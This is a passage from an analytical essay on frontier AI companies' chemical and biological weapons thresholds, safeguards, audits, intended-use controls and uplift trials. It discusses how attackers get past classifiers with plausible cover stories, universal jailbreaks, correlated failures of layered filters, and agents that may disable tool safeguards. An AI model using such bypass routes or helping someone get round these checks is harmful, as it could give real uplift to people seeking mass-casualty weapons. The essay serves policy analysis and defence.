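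The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

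### The companies' thresholds

These laws largely let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The table shows the limits that four of them set. The entries for OpenAI come from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the entry for Google DeepMind comes from its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | CBRN threshold | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections: classifiers, vetting of users exempt from them, continual searches for jailbreaks, security against theft |
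| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more kinds of use, plus recommendations to policymakers |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release, and stronger security |
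| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards that the company reviews before release, and stronger security |
| Amazon | The model's expert-level, interactive instruction enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | No release without appropriate safeguards |

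"Significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave a lot of room for judgement. So does the choice of baseline, the tools against which a company compares its model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon asks what its model adds to public tools and research, without fixing a date.

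Suppose novices complete a test task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% of the time with everything now public, including rival chatbots, and 25% of the time with a new model. The model adds 20 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only five against today's tools. If the baseline is updated as new tools come out, each company can truthfully report that its model adds little while the industry as a whole raises the success rate fivefold. An updated baseline shows whether withholding this one model would make a difference, but a company that wants to know how much the overall danger has grown should keep the fixed one.

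The thresholds also differ in which weapons they cover. Anthropic's and OpenAI's mention only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's framework lists nuclear and radiological risks as subjects for further research. A test of an Amazon model suggests this omission could matter. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants. The firm judged the model to be below the overall CBRN threshold, but found that it had meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded with extra filters and monitoring on those topics.

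Amazon added a safeguard that its threshold had not required. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%. A model can beat specialists at a relevant task and remain below the threshold, because Amazon's threshold is whether a non-expert could reliably complete the whole process. That is a reasonable definition of a catastrophe, but it is late to start building safeguards at that point.

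### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic made the best-documented decision under one of these frameworks in May 2025. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until then the company had released every model under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and protecting its parameters, or *weights*, from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing.

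Anthropic had to move to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 early in 2025, it concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that models in the near future might, so it began preparing the protections in advance (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The next major model, Claude Opus 4, did better on the company's evaluations, and Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop CBRN weapons.

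Anthropic worried that Claude Opus 4 could let a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than before, but it had not shown that the model would do so. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", and that in unclear cases the company wanted to lean towards caution. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, after ruling out the need for the next level up. It kept the option of loosening the protections if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

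As a result of the decision, Anthropic put classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs to block a narrow class of CBRN information. It also set up monitoring to detect jailbreaks, paid outsiders to find them and planned to retrain the classifiers on those discovered. It used more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the model's weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights take up so much space, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, which would give the company a better chance of noticing a theft.

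Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would give an attacker a long chain of help, not to block every easily found fact or one-off jailbreak. It admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic's redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's argument that these measures met the standard.

Anthropic accepted extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions because of a risk it had not confirmed, which is good evidence that a written threshold can change what users get. It is weaker evidence that the company would follow the rule under pressure, because it had prepared the safeguards beforehand and probably did not have to choose between following its policy and launching on time.

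### Eleven months without the filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the new classifiers had been off from May 2025 until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

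A setting meant for internal use caused the gap by switching off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. After finding the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors and staff had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests by others. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

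The harm was probably small, but the episode shows how much a safeguard can differ in practice from its documentation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, listed the classifiers among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It had not considered the contractor platforms. The company has since raised that rating to low and now thinks other such gaps are more likely.

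Anthropic's disclosure followed from its scaling policy, which commits the company either to keep its practices in line with what it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A company without such a rule might have fixed the setting without reporting it.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, is one of several groups that have graded companies on their safety commitments. For its AI Safety Index, independent experts mark companies on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic scored 2.67 (C+), OpenAI 2.31 (C+) and Google DeepMind 2.08 (C). The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, scored below 1.2.

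The experts worked from tables of evidence by the Future of Life Institute. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets each company's framework beside the Code of Practice's requirement for clear and measurable thresholds. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) does the same for the requirements on safeguards and security, and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) for those on who decides whether to go ahead.

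*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to state a threshold at which they would pause development.

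Whether companies keep their promises is harder to score. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the publicly disclosed behaviour of 16 companies that had signed an earlier set of commitments in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Outsiders cannot tell whether a zero means that a company does nothing or only that it publishes nothing.

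All three exercises rely on documents and public behaviour, so they can miss problems that appear in neither. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade of the eight companies while Anthropic's classifiers were off for 50,000 contractors. The grade may have been fair relative to the other companies, since none of them had published a similar search of its own systems. But a high score mostly shows that a company has written good rules and discloses a lot.

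### The developer as its own examiner

Critics object that a company sets its own threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can change the threshold afterwards. This is largely true of Anthropic, which has published the most about its procedure. Its own experts draft each risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, receive the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if its argument rests heavily on its models adding little to the risk that other developers already create.

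Anthropic has also revised the policy eight times in under three years. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that the company launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without a public definition of ASL-4. The policy's change log shows that Anthropic had formally dropped the promise in March 2025, on the grounds that capabilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Eight days before launching Opus 4, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people ASL-3 security had to protect against. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which a universal jailbreak makes more likely than theft does.

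Anthropic made a deeper change in February 2026. Until then, it had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any developer can use it, and if all of them do, none will pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic kept its chemical and biological commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes, and still undertakes to maintain at least ASL-3 protections at those thresholds whatever its competitors do.

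Anthropic's May 2026 revision is the hardest to defend. It changed the threshold for novel weapons from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, and a model that helps a capable team is indeed less alarming than one that replaces its missing expert. But Anthropic changed the threshold while its models were approaching it, so it should expect people to suspect its motives.

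In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. He accepts that companies must be able to relax their rules, because otherwise nobody would write strict ones, but he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a release is pending. On this view, a threshold guides the company's judgement but does not limit it, and its value depends on how good that judgement is.

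The usual reply to critics of these assessments is that outsiders can check them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Third-party audits before release were among the three that stood out, along with risk assessments before release and the sharing of safety incidents and security information. The survey measured what experts believe would work, since few such audits existed to study.

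Outside organisations already do some checking. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among those that have tested its models, and Amazon had Nemesys test its models. METR (2026) also reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published its assessment of the text it first received and an updated assessment, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the update. That suggests an outside reviewer can affect what a company publishes. But METR reviewed the section on automated AI research, not the sections on weapons.

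Anthropic's current policy requires it to commission an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and when heavy redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. A weapons finding alone does not require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of any report, but it had not done so for the August report.

Reviewers can still use the public evidence. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 remains below the threshold for novel weapons. It found that most of the case depends on experts and non-experts who worked with the model and judged its strategy, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for this threshold dated from May 2026. Human judgement may be the best evidence available for such a complicated task, but it is slow to gather and hard for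 another laboratory to repeat.

Outside reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the company. Brent and McKelvey argue that developers' assessments give false reassurance when they rely on inadequate benchmarks and on the assumption that novices will always lack practical skill. An auditor who accepts that assumption will approve the company's conclusion.

A *safety case* is meant to make such assumptions explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long relied on similar documents. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report resembles one, and the company's current policy calls for a "strong argument" from developers rather than a fixed list of controls. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the policy leaves the choice of safeguard open. This makes compliance harder to judge, because someone has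 to decide whether the argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

Auditors are likely to be more useful for the simpler task of checking whether the promised safeguards are running. An auditor could have found the gap on the contractor platforms from a list of every route by which people could reach the models and a record of which routes had working classifiers, without needing a view on novices or pathogens. Anthropic already commissions a third party roughly once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that review excludes substantive outcomes. The auditors that the six companies have to hire by the end of December could check whether safeguards are running if the standards due in January give them access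 to the systems as well as the paperwork.

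## What a declared purpose can and cannot control: the reasoning

Intended-use restrictions depend on users telling the truth about why they want the model. An auditor can check whether a company's filters are running, but not whether each user told the truth. Part of the question of how far these restrictions can work can be settled by logic and arithmetic, without an experiment.

### Purpose and statements of purpose

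*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine developer could ask this, and so could someone hoping to make a virus that escapes immunity. A system that has only the text of the question must either refuse the developer or help the attacker. A harmful project can also consist entirely of such questions, none of them alarming on its own.

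A system with access to a user's actual purpose would therefore refuse fewer legitimate requests and assist fewer harmful ones. This is the best argument for intended-use restrictions.

Usually, though, a company has a statement of purpose, which is informative only if attackers are less likely than honest users to make it. If every honest user and every attacker ticks a box promising not to make weapons, the company learns nothing from the tick. It also learns very little when a user types "I work on vaccines" into a conversation, because an attacker can type the same thing in a few seconds.

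Wybitul proposes relying on facts that are hard to fake. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users who pass a check, such as an ID check for moderately sensitive topics and a biosafety certificate for the most sensitive. Wybitul estimates that an ID check would cost under $2 per user, and that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Nobody had tested the proposal, and the burden would fall mostly on biologists, some of them in countries that issue no suitable certificate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described such schemes as hypothetical, but companies now run them.

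An intended-use rule that nobody checks still keeps an honest company's staff from drifting into riskier work, and it leaves a record if a user lied about their purpose. But it mostly restrains people who would have behaved well anyway, plus a few who fear getting caught later.

### Two treaties built on purpose

Governments faced the same difficulty with chemicals long before generative AI. Industry uses chlorine all over the world, and attackers have used it as a weapon, so banning it outright would make no sense. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, calls this the *general purpose criterion*. According to the OPCW's *What is a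 Chemical Weapon?*, the criterion applies whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's lists.

In addition to the test of intent, the drafters required the types and quantities of a chemical to fit the purpose its holder claims. A factory that says it makes pesticide but stores twenty times the ingredients it could use cannot rely on its statement. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's treaty office, National Authority CWC, describes this objective test as protection against abuse of the test of intent.

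Members then have to declare certain chemicals and facilities, and inspectors make routine visits to compare what is there with the declarations, checking only what the country has declared. If a member suspects cheating, it can ask for a *challenge inspection* anywhere on another member's territory, at very short notice, and the other member may not refuse. The treaty also limits when a buyer's promise is enough to allow trade. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes three lists of chemicals. Members may not send anything on the first two lists to a non-member. They may send chemicals on the third, which have large commercial uses, if the buyer certifies the end use and pledges not to pass them on.

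The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, rests on the same idea. It bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. But it has no inspectors. Members exchange declarations to build confidence, and only 48 did so for 2016, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. When the United States accused it in 1981 of supplying toxins for use in Laos and Cambodia, two UN expert groups investigated and reached no conclusion.

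Even so, biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared, and CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, gives the convention much of the credit. This is some support for rules without verification, since governments care about their reputations and a shared norm can restrain them. But such weapons were also hard to make, and nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. If AI makes them easier to make, restraint will depend more on the norm.

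Negotiators put verification back on the agenda in 2022 and had agreed on most of a draft report by August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They have adopted none of it, and their last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December. NTI points out that verification is difficult partly because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. Vaccine plants normally have fermentation tanks, so an inspector who found them there could not conclude that the plant was making weapons.

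The treaties are only a partial guide for AI, because they bind fewer than 200 governments, whose factories stay in one place, while a model provider may have millions of users and no site to visit. The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities does carry over, since a provider can compare a user's questions with what the declared work would require. A technician who says she makes cattle vaccines has little reason to spend a month asking about an unrelated human virus. Behaviour over a month is harder to fake than a form, but to judge it the provider has to keep and examine people's conversations, and Wybitul lists surveillance among the risks of linking identities to requests.

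### Twenty malicious conversations in a million

The rarity of attackers limits every control that tries to pick them out. For example, a provider might handle 1,000,000 biology conversations, 20 of them malicious. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate.

If the provider relies on a declaration alone and all 20 users lie, it stops none of them. Now suppose it uses a classifier that catches 95% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. The classifier stops 19 of the 20. It also flags 0.1% of 999,980 legitimate conversations, or about 1,000. The share of flags that are correct, called *precision*, is

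19 / (19 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%.

So more than 50 legitimate users get a refusal for every attacker stopped, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one legitimate conversation in 1,000. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only one in roughly 53,000.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same base-rate problem in detectors that look for AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector with a good overall score produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. At 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would have been correct. The results also depended on how closely the innocent cases resembled attacks. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of the alerts were correct when all the innocent cases were plainly harmless, but only 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. In biology, the innocent people whose work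 most resembles an attack are virologists and toxicologists, so the 1,000 wrong refusals would fall disproportionately on them, and some would be refused every day.

The provider could therefore check the purpose of flagged users. If the check cleared 90% of the legitimate users and 10% of the malicious ones, about 100 legitimate users would still be refused, and about 17 of the 20 malicious conversations would stay blocked.

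| Control | Malicious conversations stopped, of 20 | Legitimate conversations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration alone | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | 19 | About 1,000 |
| Classifier, then a purpose check on flagged users | About 17 | About 100 |
| Classifier, then an unchecked declaration from flagged users | 0 | 0 |

The check spares 900 legitimate users and lets about two more malicious conversations through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who the people are. If each of the 20 malicious users could kill thousands, sparing scientists some inconvenience does not justify letting two more through. If most of the 20 could never carry out an attack, and the 900 include people developing treatments, the check is probably worth using.

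The most worrying case, in the bottom row of the table, is a provider that lets flagged users continue once they state a legitimate purpose, without checking it. Anyone willing to lie can then bypass the classifier, so the safeguard is weaker than if no declaration were accepted.

A purpose check that grants exemptions limits how many attackers the provider can stop. It cannot stop a conversation that the classifier missed, and it wrongly clears 10% of the attackers, so the provider can stop at most 18 of the 20. A stricter classifier hardly helps. If it caught 99% of malicious conversations but flagged 1% of legitimate ones, the two controls together would stop 17.8 attackers on average instead of 17.1, but refuse about 1,000 legitimate users instead of 100. Improving the check helps more. If it wrongly cleared only 2% of malicious users, the original classifier and the better check would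 stop 18.6 on average and still refuse only about 100 legitimate users.

The example counts conversations, but one attacker can try many times. With a 5% miss rate and independent attempts, someone who tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. The provider can prevent this only by tracking users across conversations, for instance by reviewing or closing an account after repeated flags. Virologists also collect repeated flags, and a simple count would punish them first, so the provider has to look at what the flagged conversations contain.

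### Layers that fail together

Because any single control has limits, companies usually combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses, an approach called *defence in depth*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a core principle of risk management but finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in different cases. Two filters that each miss 5% of malicious conversations will together miss 0.25%, or one in 400, if their failures are independent. If both miss the same conversations, they still miss 5%, and the second filter adds no protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example about methods for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail once in 10 billion cases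 if their failures are independent, and once in 10 cases if they are perfectly correlated.

Real safeguards fall between those extremes. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that layers built from the same family of models, or weak in the same language, tend to fail together. Using a more capable model as the second checker may not fix this, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve. Overlap should limit wrong refusals, because two filters that refuse the same innocent people turn away fewer people in total than two that refuse different ones. In one test, though, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that interactions between the layers cancelled that benefit.

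With CBRN misuse, the shared weakness is often the user's cover story. The table sorts the controls by the evidence each one uses.

| Control | Evidence | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, contract, sign-up form | The user's word | Anyone willing to lie |
| Refusal training | The conversation, including the user's explanation | Someone with a convincing explanation |
| Classifier | The content of questions and answers | Someone whose questions look like ordinary research |
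| Identity and employer check | Outside records | A real scientist with a hidden purpose |
| Review of the whole account | The pattern across many conversations | Someone who needs only one answer |
| Screening of orders for DNA and other materials | What the person buys | Someone who already has the materials |

A contract, a sign-up form and a model that takes users at their word together protect little more than one of them would, because one convincing lie gets past all three. An identity check adds much more to a classifier than a contract would, because it draws on records the user did not write. For a real scientist who gets past both the identity check and the classifier, account review and the screening of orders matter most.

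RAND (2026), in a report led by Guerra, applies similar reasoning to the whole path to an attack and proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to information and AI tools, one expands the screening of products and customers, two detect misuse and share warnings, and three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing the source of an attack and rapid response to outbreaks. Against a well-funded group or a state, the prospect of getting caught may work better than restrictions. Outbreak response also works even if everyone misjudged the attacker's purpose.

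The layers also have to cover combinations of tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that safeguards built into individual biology programs are unlikely to be enough, because an AI agent using a program may ignore or disable them. It recommends coordinating controls across the model, the tools and the service that runs them.

### Can the model settle the question?

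The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against trying to build safety into models in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. Their reason is that a model cannot determine why someone is asking. A phishing email, they point out, is an ordinary email with a malicious link, and the model that writes the email has no information about what is behind the link. Similarly, they argue, most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns bioengineering in general, so to guarantee that a model would not help, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

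A model cannot read intentions, and both the treaties and the arithmetic support this conclusion. There is also a good case for preferring account review, because an analyst can sometimes use an actual attack as evidence of what the user intended.

Their biology example holds up less well today. In 2024 they could say that the dangerous information was already online and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. Troubleshooting is one of those hard parts, and models have since become good at it. That makes leaving the model open more dangerous, though it doesn't make the model any better at identifying who is asking.

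The argument also has a gap, because refusal can still be worthwhile when a model does not know a user's purpose, even though it turns away legitimate users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later note to the essay. They write that a model cannot tell whether an intimate image is consensual, but that refusing to generate any nudity is a worthwhile tradeoff that many developers make. Refusing to write any emails would not be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a developer can reasonably refuse everyone by default, and let vetted scientists apply for access, for a narrow set of answers that few people need and that could contribute to mass deaths. Refusing all questions about general cell biology would turn away far too many legitimate users.

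Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, similarly argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that developers have to work out which. How the model reaches users affects the answer. A hosted model can have modest built-in safeguards if account checks and review back them up. An open-weight model has no such backing, so more depends on the developer's choices before release and on controls on physical materials.

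## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Refusing scientists' requests in order to stop attackers makes sense only if the model would give the attackers real help. Researchers use an *uplift trial* to estimate how much the model helps. They recruit people with a known level of training and split them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, but only one gets the model. The other, the *control group*, usually has ordinary internet access. Experts score the work without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the estimated uplift.

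Chance alone produces some gap. Researchers usually call a gap *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size.

The task also affects what a trial measures. If participants write a plan, the trial measures how good their ideas look to an expert, not whether they could carry them out in a laboratory. Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Leaving them on measures how much the released product helps, and turning them off measures how much someone who bypassed them would gain.

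### The planning trials of 2024

The two trials NIST drew on for its generative AI profile both asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. In one, RAND assigned 15 teams to work with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that chance alone would, 64% of the time, produce a gap between the two groups as large as the one RAND found.

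OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them experts with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, since a trial that compares many outcomes will usually show a large gap somewhere by chance. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused their requests, while OpenAI supplied a research version with weaker guardrails, so the two trials did not measure quite the same thing.

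NIST described the help as minimal, but neither trial could show that it was zero. A trial with about 25 people in each group will often miss a modest effect, such as the experts' gain of nearly one point in ten.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 trial found a much larger gap. Participants again planned a biological weapon on paper, with eight to ten people in each condition. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with the internet alone, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 times as high.

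A ratio is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. A rise from 10% to 25% and a rise from 35% to 89% are both about 2.5-fold, but only the second ends with plans that experts would consider nearly complete. The ratio is also unstable in small groups, since one person in a group of ten who scores 80% instead of 20% raises the average by six points.

The trial's results were noisy, but they justified Anthropic's move to ASL-3 because they gave good reason to stop ruling out serious help to novices. They are only weak evidence that novices with Opus 4 could make a weapon. In an earlier exercise that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A laboratory exercise with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

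### Tests of the model alone

Trials are slow, so companies rely heavily on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that the model answers without a human participant. The table shows the scores that Krishna and colleagues report for two Amazon models on the benchmarks in the company's weapons assessment.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82% | 82% |
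| WMDP, chemistry | Answer 408 questions of the same kind | 63% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Find the fix for one error in each of 108 laboratory procedures | 34% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | Write long answers about 11 real procedures | 11% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot difficult virology experiments | 15% | 29% |

The newer model did not improve on biology recall, but its scores on two of the harder troubleshooting tests roughly doubled. A company that looked only at the recall scores would have missed that improvement.

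Benchmarks are less informative about what a person gains from using a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave benchmark questions to novices, some with models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards. But the novices did worse than the models did alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, a little above the experts' 22%, and the latest models alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Part of the gap between the novices and the latest models exists because the novices used older models, from 2025.

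Benchmark questions are also more neatly framed than laboratory problems. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision point and asked what experiment to run next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so a different but sensible experiment could have scored badly.

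RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop when it tested seven models on biology software that normally takes an expert to run. Many of the models scored near 80% when asked which program performs a given function. All seven did worse when the question came as part of a realistic project, and most could not operate the programs with perfect consistency.

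### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of practical work ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had access only to the internet.

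In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to make was harmless. The organisers told them the goals and gave them safety training but no instructions. Participants chose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff assessing them could not tell which group had made each one.

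Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five without (6.6%).

The other results were better for participants with access to a model, who had a higher success rate than the control group on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the control group. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the organisers recorded. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks statistically, they estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

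The range is wide because so few people finished. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, whose forecasts for the core tasks averaged 12% without models and 27% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

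The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for models of mid-2025, but it does not establish that models are useless to novices. It also gives the first solid figure for how well novices do without them. The setting was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. But participants also could not study at home and had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

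### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the result as proof that a lack of hands-on skill stops novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the participants' conversations and notebooks. It concentrated on a step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. Anyone could do this on a computer, and a good model should have been able to help.

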